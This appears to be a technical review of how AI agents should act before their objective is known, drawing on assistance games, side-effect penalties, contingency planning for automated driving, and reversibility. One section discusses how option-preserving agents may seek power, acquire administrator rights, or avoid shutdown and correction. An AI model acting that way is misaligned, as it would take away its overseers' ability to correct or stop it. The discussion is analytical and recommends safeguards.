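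Theorem 2.7 splits the expected value of a prefix policy into two parts. If the human reveals the objective at step t, and s_i is the state at step i, the value is

```
(1 − γ) × E[ Σ γ^i × mean reward(s_i), for i = 0 to t ]
    + E[ γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t) ]
```

The mean reward of a state is its average over all the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities. POWER measures how well the agent could pursue those objectives from that state if it knew which one was true:

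```
POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]
```

In the proof, the assistant can't tell the objectives apart before the reveal, so its expected reward in a state is the mean across the objectives. After the reveal, it gets the best attainable value for the true objective, so its expected value is the average of those best values. Subtracting R(s) avoids counting the reward at step t twice, and the factors containing γ convert totals into an average per step.

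Like option value, POWER depends on choosing after the objective is known. The mean-reward term adds the benefit of useful work in the meantime. The assistant should consider only POWER if every state has the same mean reward, and only mean reward if every state has the same POWER. As the expected wait grows without limit, maximising mean reward becomes optimal.

In this formula, the loss from making one objective unreachable is finite, whereas the centroid calculation gives it an infinite cost. Enough reward under the other objectives can outweigh that loss, so an optimal prefix policy may take an irreversible step that makes one reading's objective unreachable. A designer who wants to protect unlikely readings has to give their losses enough weight in the reward functions or put an approval gate before such steps.

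### How soon the answer has to come

Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the human has the same probability *p* of revealing the objective at every step, so the average wait is 1/*p* steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption to a designer who knows only the average wait, because it adds the least further information about the timing. Under this assumption, the time already waited doesn't help the assistant predict the remaining wait, so the best action depends only on the current state.

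Under this assumption, the assistant can find its prefix policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision process with a new reward function and a new discount factor:

```
R'(s)        = (1 − p) × mean reward(s) + p × mean V*(s)
new discount = (1 − p) × γ
```

On reaching a state, the assistant learns the objective with probability *p* and can then collect the best attainable value from there, V\*. With probability 1 − *p* it learns nothing, collects the mean reward, and faces the same situation at the next step. This reduces the task to an ordinary decision problem, which can be solved efficiently, whereas problems with hidden information are very hard in general. The designer still has to compute V\* for each possible objective, which is manageable for three readings but would need sampling for a large set.

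A constructed example shows the trade-off. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot must choose between two places to wait. X is a workshop whose door locks permanently behind the robot. Its mean reward is 0.6 per step, so its mean best value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Y is a hall with access to many rooms. Its mean reward is only 0.5 per step, but its mean best value is 9 because the robot can go to the right room once it knows the objective.

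Both places have the same new discount, so the robot should choose the one with the larger R'. The hall wins when

```
0.5(1 − p) + 9p > 0.6(1 − p) + 6p
```

which simplifies to 3.1*p* > 0.1, so *p* must exceed about 0.032. That corresponds to an average wait of about 31 steps. The table gives the expected value of staying in each place, counted from the robot's arrival.

| Chance of an answer at each step | Average wait in steps | Value of X | Value of Y |
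|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.00 | 5.37 |
| 0.032 | 31 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.00 | 7.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.00 | 8.64 |

The sooner the robot expects an answer, the more it gains by keeping its options open. If it expects to wait 100 steps, the extra 0.1 per step in the workshop is worth more in total than the flexibility of the hall, so locking itself in is the better choice.

The average wait alone does not determine whether the hall is the better choice, though. If the robot knew exactly when the answer would come, the hall would be better under Theorem 2.7 only if the answer came within 13 steps. A random wait that averages 31 steps ends within 13 steps about a third of the time, and discounting gives those early answers more weight.

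Real users may not fit the constant-probability assumption. Someone who has ignored a question all afternoon is probably less likely to answer in the next minute than someone who has just received it. An agent that lowered its estimate of *p* as the silence continued might wait in the hall at first and enter the workshop later. Repeated replanning would allow that change, but the fixed policy in Theorem 2.9 would not.

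### The gridworld experiment

Turner and colleagues tested the framework in two *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In both, the agent earns a reward for being on a goal square. In Options, an agent that takes the most direct route pushes a crate into a corner and can't retrieve it. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent may bump into them.

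One agent simply maximised the goal reward. The other used *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other objectives. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

```
R_AUP(s, a) = R_goal(s, a)
              − (λ / n) × Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |
```

Q_i is the best value still attainable for auxiliary objective *i* after the action, *n* is the number of auxiliary objectives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues used 20 randomly generated auxiliary objectives. Random objectives can be useful because many objectives depend on the same things. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that spills paint, which interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor.

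Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the correction came at step 10. The researchers scored an agent on a true objective it had not seen by adding the reward it had collected by then to the best value still attainable from its position. They repeated this for 1,000 random objectives, the intended objective (reach the goal without the side effect), and its exact inverse. The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

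| Comparison | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference on random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the inverse objective | −2 | −20 |

The random objectives gave a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and the discount factor was 0.996, so the maximum discounted total was 250. The mean advantage of 15.59 in Options is therefore real but modest. In Damage, the typical advantage was zero, and a minority of large gains made the mean positive. Turner and colleagues say they do not know why the two worlds differ.

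The large differences on the intended objective are unsurprising, because the researchers designed AUP to avoid exactly these side effects. The intended objective also subtracted 2 for the side effect, and losing 2 at every step totals 500, about the size of the two advantages. The results on the inverse objective are more informative. That objective rewards the side effect, yet the AUP agent lost little by avoiding it for ten steps, because the agent could still cause the side effect after the correction. The ordinary agent had no comparable way to recover when the intended objective turned out to be the true one.

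This experiment tested AUP, an existing side-effect penalty. Turner and colleagues did not compute the optimal prefix policy for either world, so the results do not show how close AUP comes to it. They also note that they had not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. AUP penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, including an improvement, whereas Theorem 2.7 counts an improvement as a benefit.

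### Where the probabilities come from

Both theorems take the distribution over objectives as given. For an ambiguous request, someone has to list the readings, write a reward function for each, and estimate how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty is hard to specify. If the list omits the intended reading, the POWER term measures the agent's ability to do things the user doesn't want.

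A language model can help write the list of possible goals during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the human has one fixed goal from a predefined set. Its example is a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. A designer could not have listed every such goal in advance.

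The GOOD method has a language model propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue and remove the unlikely ones. In one version, the model compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the one that better fits the conversation. GOOD then uses each set's wins and losses to estimate how plausible the set is and how certain that estimate is. The agent acts on sets that pass a threshold and can raise the others in conversation.

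In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, agents that tracked goals in this way matched simulated users' preferences better than agents without explicit goal tracking. Ma and colleagues do not guarantee that the estimates converge on the truth. Their agent tracks which goals are still plausible, but it has no counterpart to the POWER term, so the method does not make it favour actions for keeping several of those goals achievable. GOOD could supply the objectives, and the delayed specification game could supply the rule for acting.

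### When the answer depends on what the agent does

The random reveal also rules out asking, since the assistant cannot make the human answer any sooner. In the robot example, a question that raised the chance of an answer from 0.1 to 0.5 per step would increase the expected value in the hall from 7.11 to 8.64, so it would be worth up to 1.53 units of reward. In the workshop, the value is 6 whatever the chance of an answer, because the robot can no longer use the information. An agent should therefore ask before it gives up its options.

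In most assistance games the human also acts, and the assistant learns by watching. Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny versions, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10^400 structures. The assistant predicts the goal and the human's next actions, then searches through possible futures to choose its own actions.

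With a simulated human, the search-based assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the search-based assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for an expert human.

Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles staged execution. Digging out a foundation requires little knowledge of the finished house, so the assistant can do it early, but the final decorations depend on details that only the human knows. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the human removed a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. However, these mistakes are reversible, since removing a misplaced block restores the lost point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence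 about how such an assistant would handle irreversible steps.

An assistant that learns from what people do can misread an action so badly that the human can't correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top.

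Suppose the human wants both at the side, and the robot gives that shape a prior probability *b*. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone. Someone building the mixed shape could place either block first, so they would start at the side half the time. When the human places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief in the correct shape to

```
b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)
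```

If *b* is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing the first block on top doesn't help either, because the robot then concludes that the human wants the mixed shape. When *b* is below one third, no move by the human prevents the mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human anticipates its reaction. A human who wanted the mixed shape would do better to start on top, because the robot would then certainly respond correctly. Starting at the side therefore signals the other shape, and the robot's belief in that shape approaches certainty as the human is assumed to be more rational. Their method plans for one uncertain step followed by a fully informed phase, the same division as in Theorem 2.7 with a very short wait. The method is exact only when the human can signal each goal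 with a different first action without hindering the task. The demonstration uses modelled humans, and real users may not choose their actions as signals.

An assistant can also distort the information it receives. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines when an assistant benefits from interfering with what the human observes. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) examines a subtler influence, in which an assistant's proposals affect what the user reveals and take effort to evaluate. In the file clean-up, the same busy person might respond differently to "should I delete these 4,000 invoices?" and "should I archive them?" A model in which the true objective simply arrives cannot represent either problem.

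When the interaction repeats, the human and the assistant must also agree on what each signal means. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for this setting, in which the human's preference may change from round to round. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. In their model, an action in one round never removes an option in the next, so the guarantee does not cover the choice between the workshop and the hall.

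### Keeping options open and gaining power

The most serious objection to option-preserving agents is that an agent can preserve its options by gaining power. POWER comes from a 2021 paper on this tendency by Turner, Smith and colleagues. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal under most reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. An agent that has been switched off can pursue hardly any objective, so keeping options open usually means staying on.

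An agent waiting to learn what "clear the old files" meant could do more under all three readings if it had administrator rights over the whole server. Acquiring those rights is an improvement by the measure in Theorem 2.7 unless the reward functions penalise it. Turner and colleagues warn that in some environments an agent should not maximise its own POWER, because it might prevent people from correcting it or travel so far away that they could no longer easily reach it.

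Their model can't represent an agent that blocks correction, because the objective is always revealed. Within the model's assumptions, an agent that could influence the reveal would usually have a reason to bring it forward, as the robot in the hall does. The Off-Switch Game, described in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about shutdown. A robot that is uncertain what the human wants, and treats the decision to switch it off as evidence, can do better by leaving the switch alone. The argument depends on that uncertainty, so it gives no protection once an agent is confident in the wrong reading.

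Researchers disagree about how much the power-seeking results predict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this will lead agents to pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money is useful for almost anything, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the appeal of power often fails to predict which option an agent will choose, but predicts more when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach.

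Turner has also cautioned that trained policies do not optimise reward, which weakens any inference from optimal policies to trained systems. This is less reassuring for the planners considered here, because they do optimise the formal objective they receive. Given Thorstad's point about bank robbery, every candidate goal should therefore include the limits the user takes for granted, such as not acquiring new permissions.

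AUP offers some protection because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, but the gridworlds hardly test this feature. Turner and colleagues tried a version that penalised gains and credited losses, and it chose the same actions as AUP in both worlds.

A different remedy is to preserve the user's options instead of the agent's. *AvE* (2020) trained assistants to take account of human *empowerment*, roughly a person's ability to influence what happens next, without telling the assistants the person's goal. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the empowerment method significantly raised people's success rate, although those who succeeded took longer. For the file clean-up, this approach would favour keeping the user able to archive, delete or erase the files, and the agent would gain nothing by giving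 itself administrator rights.

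## Automated driving: one opening for several possible intentions

The delayed specification game describes how an assistant should act before it learns the objective. Planners for automated cars solve a similar problem several times a second. When a car approaches a junction, it may be unclear whether an oncoming driver will yield or turn across its path. The planner can compute one opening that is safe in both cases and a separate continuation for each. This opening resembles a prefix policy, but the unknown is another driver's intention, and the car's own goal never changes. All the experiments in this section ran in simulation.

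### Planning ahead and executing one step

Receding-horizon replanning comes from control engineering, where it is usually called *model predictive control*. The controller has a model of how the car's position and speed respond to steering, accelerating and braking. At each time step, it searches for the sequence of controls with the lowest total penalty over a fixed period ahead, called the *horizon*. Leaving the lane, driving below the intended speed and moving jerkily usually add to the penalty, while constraints rule out collisions. The car applies only the first control. The controller then measures the new situation and plans again, with the horizon one step further on.

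With a horizon of 3.2 seconds and steps of 0.2 seconds, each plan contains 16 controls, and the car uses only the first. The other 15 show whether that first control leads to an acceptable outcome. A controller that planned only 0.2 seconds ahead would keep accelerating towards a stationary queue until it was too late to brake.

Replanning corrects for small errors in the model, but the controller still needs a prediction of what other drivers will do. If it plans only for the most likely intention, the car may be going too fast to stop when the other driver does something else. If it looks for one path that avoids every predicted movement over the whole horizon, it may find none, and the car stays where it is, which robotics researchers call the "frozen robot" problem.

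### One opening and several continuations

Contingency planning relies on the car knowing more in a second or two than it does now. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, choose the plan that minimises

```
J_shared(opening) + Σ p(λ) × J_conting(continuation for λ)
```

where λ is one possible intention of the other driver and *p*(λ) is its probability. The opening lasts from now until the *branching time*, and its cost counts once. After that, each intention has its own continuation, whose cost counts in proportion to the probability that the car will need it.

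The car can't drive in two ways at once, so every branch must begin with the same controls. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write this as a constraint on the controls *u*:

```
u(k, i) = u(k, j)   for all branches i and j,
                    at every step k up to the branching time
```

Without this constraint, the optimiser would return an ideal plan for each intention, and the car would have to guess immediately which one to follow. Risk-aware contingency planning (RACP) meets the constraint by generating a single opening and attaching every continuation to its end.

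To see how the parts interact, suppose an oncoming driver will yield with probability 0.7 and will otherwise turn across the car's path.

| Opening | Cost of the opening | Cost afterwards if the driver yields | Cost afterwards if the driver turns | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 2 | No safe continuation | Ruled out |
| Coast | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Brake | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7.8 |

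A planner that considered only the most likely intention would accelerate. The contingency planner rules out accelerating because the car could not then avoid a collision if the driver turned. It chooses to coast, although coasting would not be the best opening for either intention if the driver's choice were known. If the probability of yielding fell below 2/7 (about 0.29), braking would have a lower expected cost than coasting.

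### One planning cycle

RACP starts with equal belief in every intention and repeats these steps:

1. It generates many short openings and discards those that the car can't physically drive or that exceed a risk limit. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, and the planner calculates it here across all the predicted intentions.
2. From the end of each remaining opening, it generates longer continuations for each intention. It discards those that are too risky under that intention and keeps the cheapest.
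3. It adds the costs, using its current beliefs as the probabilities, and selects the opening and set of continuations with the lowest total.
4. The car applies the first control.
5. The planner observes the other vehicle's new position, updates its beliefs and begins again.

The update uses Bayes' rule. For each intention, the planner multiplies its old belief by how likely the observed position was under that intention, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

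```
new belief(λ) = f(observation | λ) × old belief(λ)
                / Σ f(observation | λ') × old belief(λ')
```

If the planner initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two intentions, and the observed position is three times as likely if the driver is yielding as it is under the other intention, the probability of yielding rises to 0.75. A further observation of the same strength raises it to 0.9. The planner then gives more weight to the continuation for yielding when it chooses the next opening.

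Mustafa and colleagues tested this in highway overtaking, T-junction and intersection scenarios. The last two each had two other vehicles, and each vehicle had two possible intentions, which gives four combinations. The table shows results from 100 runs of each scenario.

| Planner | Distance covered at T-junction | Closest approach at T-junction | Collision rate at T-junction | Distance covered at intersection | Collision rate at intersection |
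|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 0% | 40.7 m | 0% |
| RACP without belief updates | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 0% | 37.7 m | 0% |
| One path avoiding all predictions | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 0% | 29.2 m | 0% |
| Most likely prediction only | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 3.94% | 42.3 m | 3.47% |

At the intersection, branching without belief updates accounts for 8.5 of the 11.5 metres that RACP gained over the single cautious path. At the T-junction, it accounts for only 2.4 of 8.1 metres, so most of the benefit there depended on learning from the other drivers' behaviour. RACP decided later than the cautious planner, so it came closer to the other vehicles and braked harder when it had to yield.

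In 30 overtaking runs, RACP took 3.84 seconds on average, compared with 4.68 for an earlier branching controller. The planner with one cautious path never completed the manoeuvre. The collision rates are hard to interpret because one of them, 3.94%, can't be a share of 100 runs, and the paper doesn't explain what it is a share of.

### Choosing the branching time

The branching time is the planner's estimate of when the other driver's intention will become clear. If the estimate is too early, the opening may leave too little room to react. If it is too late, the planner rejects good manoeuvres to guard against intentions it could soon have ruled out.

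*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) shows both extremes with a pedestrian in the road who may carry on to the right or turn back to the left. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so the planner treats the encounter as a game. It looks for paths where neither the car nor the pedestrian would do better by changing only its own path.

Their plans cover 25 steps, and the first *t_b* − 1 controls must be the same for every intention. If *t_b* is 1, no controls are shared, and the car has to pick a branch at once. With the two intentions equally likely, it has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If *t_b* is 25, the plan never branches, and the car brakes hard because both sides of the road appear blocked. If *t_b* is 5, the car can approach more efficiently, since the pedestrian will have cleared the road by the time the car arrives.

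To estimate *t_b* during the drive, Peters and colleagues calculate how the planner's beliefs would change if the pedestrian followed the path predicted for each intention. They measure the remaining uncertainty as *entropy*, which here is 1 when the intentions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The estimated branching time is the first step by which the entropy would have fallen to 0.25, whichever intention is true. With two intentions, this means the planner gives one of them a probability of about 96%. The heuristic assumes that the pedestrian follows the predicted path exactly and doesn't replan.

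The comparison is an *oracle*, which first simulates the encounter and then records when the beliefs became certain. No real car could use it, because it requires knowing the pedestrian's true intention, but it shows how much a better estimate of that time could help.

Peters and colleagues ran six-second simulations of the pedestrian encounter and of overtaking on a highway. For each scenario, they used 70 starting states and five levels of randomness in human behaviour. Planners that made a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, each of which failed in less than 1% of runs. Contingency planning with the heuristic had a lower cost than planning without any expectation of certainty, and the oracle reduced the cost further. A fixed *t_b* of 2, which assumes certainty after one control, did worse than the heuristic.

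In the T-junction tests by Mustafa and colleagues, however, a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds did better than the entropy heuristic. The car covered 91.3 metres with the fixed time, 89.9 with the heuristic and 91.7 with an oracle. The fixed time probably did well because they had chosen a suitable value. When they compared different branching times with the oracle in two of their scenarios, values near the middle of the horizon worked well. With 2.0 seconds or less at the T-junction, the planner found no path within the risk limit and fell back on the least risky one. A fixed time can therefore work in a familiar situation, but an agent with an unfamiliar request would have no such tests to draw on.

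### When waiting stops being possible

The car may need more time to become certain than it has before it must choose. Bouzidi and colleagues calculate both times. For each prediction, they work out a *driving corridor*, the set of positions that the car can safely occupy at each moment. Two corridors may overlap now even though one will soon require the car to accelerate and the other to brake. To find how long the car can postpone the choice, the planner works backwards from the end of both corridors to the last moment at which a single position and speed still allows the car to follow either.

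In one intersection scene with 12 other road users, resolving the uncertainty would have taken an estimated 1.7 seconds, but the planner could postpone the decision for only 0.9 seconds. It replaced the faster corridor with a more conservative one that covered the same predicted behaviour and allowed a longer wait. When no such corridor exists, the planner shortens the branching time to the feasible maximum and branches despite the remaining uncertainty. A version that did not check whether the decision could be postponed long enough failed to cross the intersection safely.

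Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated 100 attempts to merge into a gap in traffic.

| Planner | Completed | Aborted | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely prediction only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 m/s |
| One plan for the four likeliest predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 m/s |
| Two branches, no postponement check | 94% | 6% | 0% | 8.18 m/s |
| Two branches with the check | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 m/s |

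Most of the difference here came from branching. The postponement check changed the completion rate by only two runs in 100, although it was decisive in the intersection scene. Adding a third branch did not increase the number of completed merges.

### Intentions that become clear at different times

If a plan can branch only once and several people are nearby, the car must either delay branching until everyone's intention is clear or commit before then. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch more than once. If two pedestrians each have two possible intentions, there are four combinations, each with its own plan. All four plans share the same controls until the first pedestrian's intention should be clear, then split into two pairs. Each pair shares controls until the second pedestrian's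 intention should be clear. The second branching time can differ between the pairs because the first pedestrian's choice affects how the encounter develops.

In 100 paired simulations of the two structures, the second pedestrian started moving later than the first. A run succeeded if the car passed both pedestrians in time without a safety violation. The success rate was 66% with the older structure, which has one branching time, and 94% with the new one, which has two. In the 62 runs that both methods completed, the new method reduced the cost by 15% and the variation between successive controls by 26%. Branching more often was not always better, since these figures imply that the older structure succeeded in four of the six runs where the new one failed. In some failures the car became too cautious and stopped, and in others the solver did not converge and the car broke the safety limits.

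The average computing time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step, partly because the new solver works on the combinations in parallel. Each step represents 0.2 seconds of driving, so the method is still too slow for real-time use on the hardware tested. In a single overtaking demonstration with four uncertain vehicles and 16 combinations, the car completed the manoeuvre with several branching times but not with only one.

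A request can also contain separate ambiguities. A user who asks an agent to "clear the old files off the project server" might explain what counts as old before deciding what should happen to the files. If the plan had two branching times instead of one, the agent could start marking the right files after the first answer instead of waiting for both.

### Why replanning is not enough

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where a controller that replans at every step still needs branches, even though it can change course whenever it learns something. The paper reports time in blocks of five actions, and an agent that never reaches its goal uses all 50 blocks in the episode.

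In one example, the direct route to the goal takes 10 blocks but crosses ice. Half the time, the agent falls through and can't get out. If a fall counts as 50 blocks, the expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 blocks, while a detour takes 20. Many planners that use learned models predict only the average of the outcomes. On the ice, that average is a position between crossing and falling, which doesn't reveal the danger, so the planner takes the direct route. Replanning after a fall doesn't help, because no plan can then reach the goal.

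Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no replanning schedule fixes this. Two worlds can have the same average prediction even if the ice always holds in one and breaks half the time in the other. A planner given only the average must behave the same way in both. With the numbers above, taking the detour wastes 10 blocks in the first world, and crossing wastes 10 in the second. The planner's expected losses in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 10 blocks, however often it replans.

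The other example concerns missing information. Two doors lead to the goal in 10 blocks each, but one of them is locked at random, and a wrong guess adds 8 blocks. Guessing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 blocks on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 blocks, for a total of 12. The table also includes a constructed variation in which the wrong door traps the agent until the episode ends.

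| Plan | Wrong guess adds 8 blocks | Wrong guess traps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a door | 14 | 30 |
| Visit the switch, then use a door fixed in advance | 16 | 31 |
| Visit the switch, then use the open door | 12 | 12 |

A planner that searches only for fixed sequences of actions can represent the first two plans but not the third. It therefore counts the visit to the switch as wasted time and guesses, even when a wrong guess is irreversible. Replanning would let the agent use the information from the switch, but the agent never goes there.

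CoLaP, the planner that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, gives such visits a value. For each candidate, it samples eight possible futures and groups them by what the agent would observe after one or two blocks. Each group then takes whichever of two continuations has the lower total time. With *T*(*G*, *c*) as the total time for group *G* under continuation *c*, the comparison is

```
with branching:     Σ over groups of [ min over c of T(G, c) ]
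without branching:  min over c of [ Σ over groups of T(G, c) ]
```

The first quantity is never larger than the second, because each group gets its own best continuation. The comparison is the same as in Fisher's formula for option value, with times to minimise instead of benefits to maximise. The agent executes the first two blocks of the main plan and then replans, so it uses the alternative only to show that an opening is worth taking.

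Proposition 3 in the paper states that branching gains nothing if one continuation is best for every group. Under idealised assumptions, this happens whenever each future has either ended in the irreversible outcome or reached the same state as all the other surviving futures. On the ice, an agent that has fallen has no useful choice left, and one that hasn't fallen has learned nothing that would change its route. Branching helps only if the agent observes something before the irreversible outcome that changes what it should do next, such as the ice creaking while it can still turn back.

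Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, seven of which included irreversible accidents such as a fall or a broken arm. It reached the goal in 66.8% of episodes on average, compared with 60.0% for the next best method and 45.4% for the published planner for the world model that CoLaP uses. It was best or joint best on all six navigation and reaching tasks. On the three tasks that involved moving objects, it did worse than policies trained directly on recorded behaviour. In the task where a cube could fall into a hole, for example, CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of episodes and the best policy in 32.5%. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute these failures to planning problems that would remain without the hazard.

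The evidence for branching itself is mixed. On four tasks where accidents came without warning, adding branching raised average success from 88.9% to 91.4%, a small gain consistent with Proposition 3. But in the main comparison, what appears to be the same planner without branching averaged 80.0% on those tasks, which would make the gain much larger. On the locked-door task, branching raised success from 59% to 87% when the planner could use the true simulator. With the learned model, CoLaP reached 71%, only slightly above the 68.5% of a planner that sampled futures differently and did not branch.

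More of the improvement came from how CoLaP estimates the remaining time to the goal. Its estimate can differ by direction, so entering a hole may take one block while leaving it takes longer than the episode. CoLaP learns this from recordings in which no agent gets out, and nobody has to label the falls as failures. On the four tasks, planners with this estimate averaged 88.9%, against 61.1% for planners whose estimate had to be the same in both directions.

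### How long a delay is worthwhile

Even when observations are useful, waiting for more eventually stops being worthwhile. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies an agent that must travel to one of two rewards. The agent knows the value of one and gets noisy observations of the other at set times, while delay and movement are both penalised. The paper computes the best policy, which often delays the choice, especially when the rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for delay is small. This held for two quite different models of how the agent moves.

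They also derived a limit on how many observations can be worth waiting for. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation, then after *j* observations the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

```
σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1))
```

The possible gain from waiting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*j*. In the worked example, σ is 0.5, waiting for another observation costs 0.05, and reaching either reward costs at most 0.0253. The proof assumes, in favour of waiting, that travel costs nothing after the next observation, so it compares the possible gain with 0.05 − 0.0253 = 0.0247. The possible gain is 0.0267 after seven observations and 0.0235 after eight, so the agent can ignore any observation after the eighth. The limit applies only if waiting for one observation costs more than reaching either reward.

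When observations become clearer near the uncertain reward, the best policy sometimes moves towards it even though the current estimate favours the other reward. The agent accepts a longer journey back to get better evidence. For a file clean-up, this suggests that the best early step is not always part of the most likely plan. It may be worth preparing a list for an unlikely reading if the user's reaction would show which reading they meant.

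### From another driver's intention to a user's request

A designer could apply this structure to conflicting readings by replacing each intention λ with a candidate goal. The agent would then look for one opening that leaves a good continuation for every goal. An agent with a deadline could also use the feasibility calculation to work out how long it can wait before one of the goals becomes unachievable.

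The cost function itself would have to change to handle conflicting readings. A car should make safe progress whatever the pedestrian intends, so a single function can score the opening. When a request has conflicting readings, the same opening may be useful under one goal and harmful under another, as copying the old files was. The agent would need a separate cost for the opening under each reading, with all the costs on a comparable scale.

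Weighting readings by probability could still lead the agent to sacrifice an unlikely one, as in the delayed specification game. The formulation by Peters and colleagues requires the car's path to satisfy the safety constraints for every intention with a probability above zero. A ban on copying unlawful records would therefore be safer as a constraint on the opening than as another term in the cost function.

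The larger difference is that a car can learn more about a pedestrian's intention just by watching the pedestrian walk, while a user who has typed a request and left reveals nothing further as the agent works. A branching time that depends on passive observation may therefore never come, and an agent that expected it to would postpone the decision until one of the readings was no longer feasible.

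The locked door is a closer match, because the agent has to act to get the information. Asking the user corresponds to visiting the switch. Judging by Proposition 3, a question is useful only if the answer arrives before the irreversible step and at least two possible answers call for different actions.

Bayes' rule also requires a model of how people behave under each hypothesis. Reasonable models exist for driving, since a driver who intends to turn left usually slows down and moves across. An agent would need to know how likely a user is to give a particular reply, or not reply at all, under each reading. In the simulations by Peters and colleagues, the other person always had one of the intentions on the planner's list, whereas a user may mean something the agent has not considered.

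## Reversibility Classes: deciding which steps can be undone

The agent's list of readings may not include the one the user intended. Reversible steps give some protection against this, because an agent that can return to where it started can still pursue a goal it hadn't considered. But the agent has to know which steps are reversible before it takes them. Planning researchers search a formal model for actions that would undo a step, while some builders of software agents label each tool by whether its effects can be undone.

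### Reversibility as a planning problem

Much of the current theory builds on Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*. An action *a* is reversible from a state *s* if some sequence of actions π leads back to *s*:

```
π[a[s]] = s
```

Here *a*[*s*] is the state after the action, and π[…] is the state after the whole sequence. The action is *uniformly reversible* over a set of states if the same π undoes it from every state in the set where the agent can take the action.

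Loading a package onto a truck is uniformly reversible, because unloading it at the same place always restores the earlier state. A command that switches a lamp off, and also works if the lamp is already off, is not uniformly reversible. If the lamp was on, the agent undoes the command by switching it back on, and if it was off, the agent does nothing. No single sequence of actions works for both cases, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards unless it remembers whether the lamp was on.

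Med, Chrpa and colleagues generalised this point in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024). If an action changes something that its preconditions don't specify, no single undo procedure works from every state. Overwriting a file is an example, since the command accepts a file with any contents. The agent can restore the old contents only if somebody saved a copy.

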